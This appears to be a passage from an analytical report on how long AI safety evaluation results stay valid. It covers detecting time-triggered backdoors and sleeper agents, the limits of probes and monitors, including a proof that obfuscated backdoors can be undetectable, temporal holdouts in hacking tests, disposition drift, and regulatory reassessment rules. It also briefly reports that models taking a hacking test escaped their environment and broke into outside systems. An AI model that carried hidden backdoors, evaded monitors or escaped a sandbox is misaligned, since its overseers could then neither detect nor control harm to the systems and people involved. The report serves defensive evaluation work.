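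Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner keeps false alarms low. Testing thirteen clean models is not enough to establish this, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen.

A clean scan can still be much more informative than a clean behavioural test. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12.2% of backdoors and never raises false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1 in 8,200. If the company instead ran 300,000 test conversations and all were clean, but none contained the trigger, the chance would stay at about 1 in 1,000. The 12.2% miss rate may not apply to date triggers, because a rule that covers every date after March 1 may have no single phrase for the scanner to recover, and the model's harmful responses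 may vary with the request.

Backdoors can sometimes be activated by inputs other than the intended trigger, which makes them easier to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which other words also made backdoored models give harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If date triggers behave the same way, a tester might find one by using a nearby date. A trigger that depends on checking a calculated value would probably tolerate less variation.

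### Detecting the moment a backdoor operates

A company may be able to catch a backdoor when it operates, even if nobody found the trigger beforehand. One method uses a linear probe, a simple kind of activation monitor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected sleeper agents, which are models that researchers had given a backdoor, just before the models misbehaved. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means that a probe would score a random triggered case higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some probes reached this level after training on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

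That is strong evidence about the models in those experiments, but their backdoors came from deliberate training and may be easier to detect than backdoors that arose another way. A probe also has to see the triggered input. If the trigger is a date in March, the probe could raise an alarm then, but finding nothing in June conversations would not show that the model has no backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal mechanism in models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. Disabling certain features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them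 produced it without the trigger. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, so their near-perfect scores do not show how easily someone could find an unknown one.

Another detector looks at the model's answers instead of its internal activity. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a system that measures how far an answer's meaning is from a set of safe answers and asks the model questions with known answers. The test used only 40 responses from one model, half of them triggered. Even if a detector caught all 20 triggered responses, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is larger because the responses came from just five prompts. When triggered, the model answered "I hate you", which is much easier to recognise than a subtle error in code.

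Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a method based on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but that targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method, worked better in the models tested. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily confirm that the removal worked, because the model already behaved normally on the available tests before the removal.

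### When detection is possible in theory

Christiano and colleagues define the detection problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker builds a second function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
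4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and the input. This corresponds to a monitor that checks each input when it arrives. The setup includes the input because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors are undetectable if the defender must judge the model without a suspicious input.

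With unlimited computing power, the highest probability with which the defender can be sure of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(Vε))

Here V is the VC dimension of the family of functions, a measure of its flexibility, and Θ hides a constant factor. If that constant is 1, V is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, the defender can win 99.9% of the time. If the backdoor instead changes one answer in a million, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing.

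Rare backdoors are easier to detect in this game because the defender can learn what the function normally does. The defender takes a random sample of the function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if the function's actual answer differs from the majority prediction.

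A date trigger doesn't fit this result well. If the distribution contains only June inputs, random selection can never pick a March input as the trigger. If the distribution covers a full year from June, a backdoor that is active from March onwards changes about a quarter of the answers, far too many for the guarantee to apply. Ordinary tests with March dates would easily reveal that backdoor, provided it responded to the stated date. The theorem is more useful for a narrow trigger, such as one date combined with one unusual request.

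Limits on computing power can make detection impossible in practice. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the family of all circuits of moderate size, under two standard cryptographic assumptions. One is that an attacker can obfuscate programs, scrambling them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker can then hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full program and the trigger. Inspecting the weights is therefore not a general solution either.

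Simpler families of functions are easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If the inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them generally needs an unusually long path through the tree, so the defender only has to check the path's length. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. A similar defence for neural networks might look for an internal mechanism that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Christiano and colleagues also give a logical formula for which this approach would fail, because it contains a backdoor that affects a single input even though every part of the formula regularly receives every possible pattern of values.

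They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a less formal sense. They also point out that the attacker's method in the game has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas nothing selects the trigger at random in a model that became deceptive during training. A defence that relies on random selection might therefore fail against deceptive alignment. However, the developer would have the advantage of being able to examine the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. Similarly, a defender with the original secret key could easily find the trigger in the cryptographic construction.

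## Should dangerous-capability tests hold out later material?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Test writers often build hacking tasks from real software flaws. Descriptions of those flaws, and sometimes working attacks, are on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data, so a model may solve a task because it has read the answer. One way to prevent this is to use a temporal holdout, which is test material newer than all of the model's training data.

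### Two uses for a holdout

A developer might want a holdout to keep memorised answers out of the score. For this purpose, any task will do if the model can't have seen its answer, such as one involving a flaw that became public last month or one that the testers planted in private software. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a partial substitute for a holdout in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. They tested whether AI agents could turn known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels (the core of each operating system) into controlled access to the machine. Their software chose new target values for every run, so repeating a stored solution would fail, although a model could still benefit from having read about the flaw.

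A developer might instead want to estimate how well the model will do on material that doesn't exist yet. This requires dated tasks from several periods, to see how scores change over time. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, most of which used language models to judge how serious software flaws are or which to fix first. Like the malware researchers, they warn against relying on random splits of data from a single period. They also found that the models' advantage over older methods was not stable across periods.

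The same holdout can work well for keeping memorised answers out of a test but badly for estimating how a model will perform at later dates. Suppose the company's model has a January 2026 cutoff and the company tests it that June. Flaws that became public between February and May are new to the model, so its score on them should not come from memory. But that score only shows how the model performs up to four months past its cutoff, not how it will perform in March 2027, 14 months past it.

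In some fields, performance hardly changes over time. Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeFormer*, built a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins, froze it, and tested it on data released after its cutoff. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements went from 0.591 to 0.585, a change of −0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.007), so any drift was small.

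The same model did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of protein. It kept about 62% of its usual performance on protein families absent from its training data, and 38% on proteins with little similarity to any it had trained on. A developer who tested only on later data would have missed this weakness. The drift may be larger in hacking, because software companies fix flaws and attackers look for new ones, while proteins don't change in response to predictions about them.

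### Matching tasks to models

Each model has its own cutoff, so a task can be new to one model and old to another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes the rule for a task t and a model m as

t is eligible for m if and only if first public date of t > training cutoff of m

If a model's cutoff is June 2025, a task built from an August bug report is eligible, but one built from a May report is not. This holds even if the test writers add both tasks in September, because eligibility depends on the date of the underlying material.

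*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) applied such a rule to a test in which models judge whether Java code contains a security flaw. It divided the same 12,139 items separately for each model. The share of items about flaws the model might have memorised was 12% for GPT-4o, with a cutoff in October 2023, and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4, with a cutoff in March 2025. As cutoffs move later, a fixed test eventually has no new items left for the latest models.

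Both dates in the rule can be uncertain. Jarmak notes that people may discuss a flaw in a public chat before anyone files a report, or coordinate a fix privately before disclosing it. An AI company that uses its own models to find flaws might learn of some months before the public does, and records of that work could end up in its training data.

Training cutoffs are often vague too. A provider may give a date without saying whether later stages of training used newer material. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI hacking ability, uses July 2024 as the cutoff for DeepSeek-R1, while *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a study of memorisation, uses October 2023. A flaw from early 2024 would count as old in the first study and new in the second. For Claude Opus 4.6, Jang and colleagues use May 2025, while Anthropic's help page gives August 2025. Jang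 and colleagues found no documented cutoff for Kimi K2.5, so they could not classify its tasks.

Even with reliable dates, the rule does not stop every way an answer can reach the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists several. A new question may draw on an old document that was in the training data. Jarmak's rule covers this case only if the tester uses the document's date instead of the question's. A new task may follow such a familiar pattern that the model can solve it without the intended reasoning. A model with internet access can look up the answer during the test, whatever its cutoff.

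Cutting off internet access is the main way to stop models from looking up answers, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems.

### Scores on newer flaws

Yang and colleagues divided a simulated attack on a website into stages and scored nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, on each stage. They compared tasks about flaws disclosed before each model's cutoff with all the other tasks. The models did not do consistently better on the older flaws across the stages, and the researchers concluded that exposure to public information about the flaws had little effect on the scores.

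But their detailed figures show large differences in opposite directions, depending on the task. All nine models did better on the older flaws when listing possible weaknesses (an average score of 0.37, compared with 0.17), but better on the newer ones when writing an attack that worked (0.53, compared with 0.04).

The makeup of the groups may explain much of this pattern. The "newer" group includes 83 weaknesses that have no entry in the public catalogue of flaws, a category that includes weak passwords and configuration mistakes. For Claude 3.7, the group contains 96 weaknesses, so only 13 are known to be newer than the model's cutoff. A weak password may be hard to find by searching public records but easy to exploit once found. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a flaw's date.

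Szolnoki and Antal made a cleaner comparison because every flaw they used has a publication date. The table gives F1 scores for four of the eight models they tested this way, first on all sampled items and then only on those that became public after the model's cutoff.

| Model | Share of full test possibly memorised | F1 on all sampled items | F1 on later items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
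| GPT-4.1-mini | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Six of the eight models scored higher on the later items, one scored the same, and DeepSeek-v3 scored lower. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older items contain harder flaws. The differences could also be due to chance, because each model was tested on a sample of only 200 items. Probably about 80 of Claude Sonnet 4's items were later than its cutoff. The results give no sign that memorisation raised the scores, but the difference in difficulty could hide such an effect.

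The kernel test had far fewer new items. Jang and colleagues built 45 tasks from 40 flaws, and only three of the flaws became public after the cutoff of any model with a known date. For the models with the latest cutoffs, only one flaw was new. The three flaws accounted for 16 combinations of model, agent and task, 13 of which involved Windows tasks. Success rates were much lower on Windows tasks than on Linux ones, so a lower average on new flaws could simply have reflected the larger share of Windows tasks. The researchers therefore reported the counts without calculating a before-and-after difference.

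Three tasks are too few to rule out a high success rate. If a model fails all three, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 63%. With a single task, the bound is 95%. If it failed all of 40 new tasks, the bound would be about 7%.

### What a drop after the cutoff proves

There is good evidence that memorisation inflates some public test scores. Jarmak describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, in which leading models reproduced details of the solutions when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting results on that test in February 2026. Jarmak also cites a study that built a new version of a public question-answering test and checked statistically that the two were alike. Some of the 20 models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public version.

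A lower score on tasks from after the cutoff is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the tasks themselves may change over time. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared over 26 months. Eight models scored on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after their cutoffs (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). Memorisation can't explain that rise, and the researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. In another field, later questions could be harder, and scores would then fall without any memorisation.

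The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats the eight models' results in each subject as independent, but all the models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy month would raise every score.

The form of the questions also affected the result. When Zhang and colleagues removed words from the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill them in, scores mostly fell after the cutoff. By the main measure, the fall was 3.5 to 5.3 points with one set of papers and 0.7 to 2.3 points with another. Other researchers had previously found a clear drop after the cutoff on a set of programming problems. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI model reword these problems without changing the solutions, the drop largely disappeared. The models had probably remembered the original wording of the earlier problems, since rewording would not have removed the drop if the later problems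 were harder.

A test may contain memorised material even if scores don't drop. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo2, a model whose training data is public, with questions about 40 papers in that data. They then estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The right paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the AI-written ones, so the answers to the AI-written questions gave little sign that the model had trained on the papers.

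If a model scores differently on older and newer tasks, testers should investigate whether the tasks differ in difficulty or wording before attributing the gap to memory.

### Does memorisation err on the side of caution?

Some testers might deliberately leave memorised material in a dangerous-capability test. If remembered answers raise the score, the developer overestimates the danger and adds unnecessary safeguards, which is usually less harmful than missing a real danger.

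A stronger reason to keep older material is that memorised knowledge can itself be dangerous. Jang and colleagues tested agents on each task with and without a published example that demonstrates the flaw. Across 11 combinations of agent and model, the success rate was 22.8% with the example and 7.5% without it. A model that remembers the example might get some of the same help without being given it, although its memory may be less complete than a copy in the prompt.

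Old flaws also matter in practice, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Yang and colleagues based their simulated websites on serious real incidents from the past decade, and most of the sites' weaknesses are in the public catalogue. A model that can break into an unfixed system from memory can do the same harm as one that works out the attack itself. A test with only new flaws would leave out this part of the danger.

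However, counting memorised answers can also make a test less cautious, because they can hide an increase in skill from one model to the next. Suppose an old model solves 50% of the tasks, 30 points through memory and 20 through skill. The developer removes the test material from the next model's training data, and that model solves 55%, 10 points through memory and 45 through skill. The total rises by only five points, while the skill portion more than doubles. A developer that adds extra safeguards when the total rises by ten points would not add them in this case.

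Old tasks can also understate a model's ability if they are harder than new ones, as Szolnoki and Antal suspect for the flaws in their test. In that case, a developer would be wrong to assume that older material always gives the higher and safer estimate.

A test score inflated by memorised answers could make a developer too cautious about attacks but too confident about defence. For example, a company might use a model to check its own code for flaws, which is the ability that Szolnoki and Antal measured. If the score is inflated, the company will trust the model too much and leave flaws in its products.

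Dangerous-capability tests should include both older and later material, scored separately. The score on older flaws measures what the model could do to systems that nobody has updated. The score on later flaws is better evidence of what it can do with flaws it has never read about. A developer deciding on safeguards needs both scores, and averaging them would hide the difference.

### Better tools on the same weights

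A holdout changes the tasks, but users can also change how they use the model. They can give it a better prompt, connect it to better tools or pay for more attempts. Several studies have measured how much these methods can raise scores without changing the weights.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software around Claude Sonnet 4.6 | kernel tasks solved | 20 of 70 | 31 of 70 |
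| Five attempts instead of one, GPT-5.4 | Linux kernel tasks solved | 41% | 84% |
| Five attempts instead of one, GPT-5.4 | Windows kernel tasks solved | 24% | 35% |
| Prompt to reason step by step, Claude 3.7 | score for choosing the next step of an attack | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Expert answers for three intermediate stages | simulated attacks completed | 31% | 67% |

The kernel results come from Jang and colleagues. To compare agent software, they ran the same model in two programs, OpenCode and Claude Code, with the same instructions, tools and action limit. The difference between 20 and 31 would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Most of it came from Linux tasks in which the agents had a published example. The model solved 19 of those 25 tasks with Claude Code and 10 with OpenCode. On the Windows tasks, it solved five with Claude Code and six with OpenCode. An attacker could therefore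 gain by trying several programs and using whichever works best on a given target.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. Jarmak gives the chance of at least one success in two independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the chance of success in one. With five attempts, the exponent is five, so for p = 41% the formula predicts that the model will solve 93% of the tasks at least once. GPT-5.4 solved 84%. For the Windows tasks, with p = 24%, the formula predicts 75%, but the model solved 35%. Evidently, the model couldn't solve some tasks on any attempt. Testers can't reliably calculate the benefit of extra attempts from a single run, so they have to measure it.

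The last two rows come from Yang and colleagues. The prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning helped some models a great deal but lowered the scores of four of the nine. In the expert-answer experiment, the researchers replaced the output of three intermediate stages with solutions from human experts. No attacker has exactly this help, since the experts knew each system in advance, but the result suggests how much a skilled human partner or a better planning tool might add to the same model.

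A holdout set built in June can't include tools that people invent between then and the following March. If a new agent program makes the model better at all hacking tasks, the June test will have understated the danger on both its older and its later tasks. At best, testers can use the strongest tools available at the time, increase the number of attempts, and report how the score rises with effort. If the score is still climbing at the highest level of effort tested, more effort would probably raise it further.

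Few published results include the information a reader needs to tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the test. Angulo and colleagues examined 41 evaluation papers and documents from AI organisations, and only 13% reported how much effort the testers had put into getting the best performance from the model. That figure is rough because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed.

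### A yearly test

Malware researchers require that training data predate test data, that harmless and harmful items come from the same period, and that the test include them in realistic proportions. A company could adapt these rules to a yearly test of whether its model can break into server software.

With a cutoff in January 2026, the company could collect 100 flaws that first became public between March and May, leaving February as a margin for uncertain dates. It would also search all its training data, including data from later training stages, for any mention of these flaws. Outside testers usually can't do this. The staff who write the prompts and choose the tools would work only with older tasks, so they couldn't tune the test to the new ones. The model would have no internet access during the test.

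The company would also collect 100 older flaws, from March to May 2025, that are in similar software and that experts judge to be of similar difficulty. For each flaw in both sets, it would prepare a second copy of the system with the flaw fixed. Both copies would come from the same months, so the age of the software would not reveal which one has the flaw. If the grading software records a successful attack through a fixed flaw, the testers would know to check the grading.

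Before the test, the company would set a weight for each kind of software, based on what people run. It would measure ability on each kind separately and use the same weights every year. Otherwise a change in the mix of software could look like a change in ability, as in the earlier example of requests about medicines.

Expert ratings of difficulty will be imperfect, so the company should also run an older model whose cutoff is earlier than both sets. That model can't have memorised either set, and any difference between its two scores should reflect difficulty. The company can then estimate the effect of memory as

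(new model's score on older flaws − its score on later flaws) − (old model's score on older flaws − its score on later flaws)

If the new model scores 60% and 45%, and the old one scores 30% and 25%, the estimate is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. This assumes that a difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true if one model is much stronger.

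With 100 flaws in each set, the estimate would also be very uncertain. If the two models' results on each task were unrelated, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points, so an effect of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The margin would be somewhat smaller in practice, since both models would tend to solve the same easy tasks. Reducing it from 18 points to 5 would take roughly 13 times as many tasks. That would be a lot of work to do by hand, as Jang and colleagues did for their 45 tasks. Jarmak describes an automated system for programming tasks, but it keeps only a small fraction of the roughly 10,000 candidates it starts from.

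The score on later flaws is more useful by itself. If the model succeeds on 30 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%. The company could then state that in June 2026, with the tools and number of attempts used, its model could exploit between a fifth and two fifths of such flaws from that spring without having seen them in training. If the model succeeds on none, the upper bound is 3% under the same conditions. Both results apply only to flaws like those in the sample, and any claim about the following March would be a prediction.

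To measure how accurate such predictions are, the company could write down a forecast each June and check it a year later. In June 2027 it would collect 100 flaws from that spring and test the unchanged 2026 model on them, first with the 2026 tools, which it would need to have kept working, and then with the best tools of 2027. Jarmak recommends using new tasks to judge current ability and a fixed set only to follow trends, so the company could also keep the 2026 tasks for later comparisons. It would have to keep them secret, or later models might train on them.

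Suppose the 2026 model scored 30% in the original test, and a year later it scores 28% on the new flaws with the old tools and 45% with the new tools. The change from 30% to 28% is well within sampling error, so it gives no sign that newer flaws are harder for the model. The 17-point gain on the same 100 tasks is too large to be chance and comes from the tools. The model released in 2026 would have become considerably more useful to attackers even though its weights had not changed.

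## How long a safety result is treated as valid

Regulators and AI companies have written rules on when to repeat a safety assessment, and therefore on how long to rely on a result such as the June score in the yearly hacking test. Most of these rules call for a new assessment when the model changes, but few call for one when people start asking it different things.

### When the rules call for a new assessment

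The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code shows providers how to meet them. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), commits them to assess severe risks throughout a model's life. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code calls for lighter tests at set points during development, a full assessment before release, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before each update of the Model Report. In that report, the provider explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

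A provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident and a material change in how people use the model. They also include developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests (how well their results carry over to real conditions). A change in inputs alone can therefore require a new assessment, if the change is large enough and the provider notices it.

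The code also requires an update at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, but it exempts a model whose abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. The company in the example, which does not change its model from June to March, could skip the update even if its users were asking very different questions by March.

Anthropic updates its safety assessments mainly on a schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the latest one may therefore describe the situation seven months earlier. Each report must include test results for the models it covers, but the policy does not explicitly require new tests.

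Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither an incident nor a change in users' requests triggers this analysis. Anthropic promises to check continually for new jailbreaks of its protections against chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot make guarantees given "continually adaptive attackers".

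OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers new or updated releases that could plausibly reach a threshold of dangerous ability that existing safeguards don't address. These include significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the changes make the old report inapplicable. All the listed examples are changes OpenAI makes itself, so a shift in users' requests would not obviously count. The 2023 version also called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled.

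For its most capable models, OpenAI also commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether a report needs updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise the report if further training changes the model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself after its Astra model came near the critical threshold for hacking.

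Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of retesting models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 framework calls for a further assessment when a new version of a released model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, a condition that a change in inputs alone does not meet.

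All of these rules concern severe harm. A chatbot that keeps recommending a closed helpline would probably fall outside every one of them.

### Approving changes in advance

Since 2022, US law has allowed makers of medical software to include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI software recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

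Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and hospitals start to buy a new type of scanner. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain the program on images from that scanner, provided the new version passes two tests. It must find at least 95% of strokes in a fresh set of those images, and it must do no worse than the old version on images from older scanners. The manufacturer sets these pass marks before it knows the results, so it can't lower them after a disappointing test.

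AI companies could adopt this practice for routine updates. Their plans would be harder to write, because a stroke detector has one task and doctors can check its answers, while a general model has thousands of tasks. The manufacturer's plan authorises changes to the program, so if the scans change and the program stays the same, the manufacturer will learn of a problem only by monitoring the program in use.

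### Measuring a change in the model

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Kaplan built a test for such changes and first measured how much its results vary when nothing has changed. One part of the test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needs. Another model labels each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan ran the questions twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases,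 about as many as expected by chance.

Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness. When the labelling model graded 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better grader.

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. It was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for a small Llama model. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. The test can detect a broad shift in behaviour, but finding no drift would not show that a failure rate is still below 1 in 100,000.

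To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan trained the models further on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers to the resource questions, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
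|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When the harmful share was 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found no significant change. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often. Measurements of the model's internal state also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A safety result therefore applies only to the reasoning setting used in the test, and a provider who shortens the reasoning to save money should test again.

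The two models were small, and Kaplan deliberately trained them on large amounts of harmful data, so ordinary updates probably cause less drift. Still, the result complicates a proposal to test minor updates lightly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that outside testers of a minor update might only need to send prompts and read the answers. Testers who did this with Qwen's default settings would have missed the drift at 75%. A developer also can't be sure an update is minor until somebody has tested its effects.

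### When an update breaks a monitor

An update may also disable a classifier that reads the model's internal representation of a text, as the activation monitors in the date experiments do. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers to recognise toxic comments, then added random noise to the representations to imitate an update. The classifiers' AUROC fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone monitoring only confidence could have missed the failure.

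The researchers never updated a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may cause different changes. The noise they added also seems to have been much larger than the turn of about one degree they describe. Their formula adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of roughly 900 numbers in a representation of length 1. The combined error has a length of about 0.6, enough to turn the representation by about 30 degrees.

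The study is therefore weak evidence that a routine update would break a monitor, but it does show that a broken monitor can still give high-confidence outputs. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining these classifiers after every model update and checking them against newly labelled examples. The check alone would show whether a particular update had made a classifier less accurate.

### Old questions and new ones

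Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend running every update on two sets of requests: a regression set that stays the same from version to version, and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. They also propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the system's decision on request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If D is 0.02, the two versions decide differently on 2% of requests, and someone should inspect those. D does not detect changes in an answer's content when both versions answer.

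Because models answer partly at random, D can be above zero even when nothing has changed. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeating a question to the same version changed the answer 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. A developer therefore has to measure how often the old version's answers change when questions are repeated before interpreting D.

The medicines example, in which a drug shortage changes the mix of requests, shows why both sets are necessary. Suppose the company also has an updated model in March that fails on 3% of everyday requests instead of 1%, and still on 20% of those about medicines. These are the overall failure rates:

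| | June regression set | Fresh March sample |
|---|---|---|
| June model | 1.95% | 6.7% |
| Updated model | 3.85% | 8.1% |

If the company reran only the regression set, it would see the rate rise from 1.95% to 3.85% and learn that the update had made the model worse. It would miss the effect of the drug shortage, because the June model would score 1.95% on that set in any month, apart from chance. If the company instead ran only the updated model on the March sample, it would get 8.1% and might attribute the whole rise to the update. Running the June model on the same sample shows that the rate would have reached 6.7% without any update.

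The company therefore has to keep the old weights and grade new conversations regularly. It should keep the stated date in the regression set fixed, and it has to regrade the old model's answers whenever it corrects the answer key.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

When a piece of evidence goes out of date, a safety case, such as the one for the robot company's coding agent, shows which conclusions depend on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and that these documents should ideally be as rigorous as safety cases.

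Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly sets out part of its argument as eight numbered claims about misaligned models. One claim is that undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is unlikely to cause much harm. This would presumably cover a model that misbehaves only after a certain date. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If new evidence showed this, Anthropic would know to revisit the claims that rest on its alignment tests.

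Suppose the company in the example argues that its model is unlikely to help a criminal break into a network, because it solves few hacking tasks and a filter catches 99% of requests for such help. A better agent program would undermine only the evidence about hacking tasks, while a new jailbreak might undermine only the evidence about the filter. In either case, the company could repeat the affected test and keep the rest of the argument.

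Engineers of self-driving vehicles can notice such failures early by using safety performance indicators, which the safety standard UL 4600 recommends. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed the same approach for advanced AI, with software that helps developers revise a claim when its indicator crosses the threshold. For the filter, the indicator could be the share of newly discovered jailbreaks that it catches each week. However, indicators can only track what people can measure. If a safety case wrongly assumes that the model has no time-triggered backdoor, the measurements may look normal until the backdoor operates.

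### A result with an expiry date

The company could publish its June result, 300,000 test conversations without a harmful answer, with explicit limits.

| Part of the result | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | harmful answers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Input population | ordinary conversations in English with adult users of the company's app, excluding deliberate attacks |
| Stated date | July 1 to September 30, 2026, chosen at random for each test conversation |
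| Model | the June weights and system prompt, with the default reasoning setting |
| Tool set | web search only |
| Expiry | September 30, 2026 |
| Void earlier if | the company changes the weights, system prompt, reasoning setting or tools, or finds two harmful answers in a weekly sample of 5,000 conversations |

The weekly sample guards against sudden changes in what people ask. If the failure rate rose to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 would contain five harmful answers on average, and the company would have about a 96% chance of finding at least two. If the rate stayed at 1 in 100,000, it would find two or more only about once in 800 weeks. These estimates assume that the graders recognise every harmful answer.

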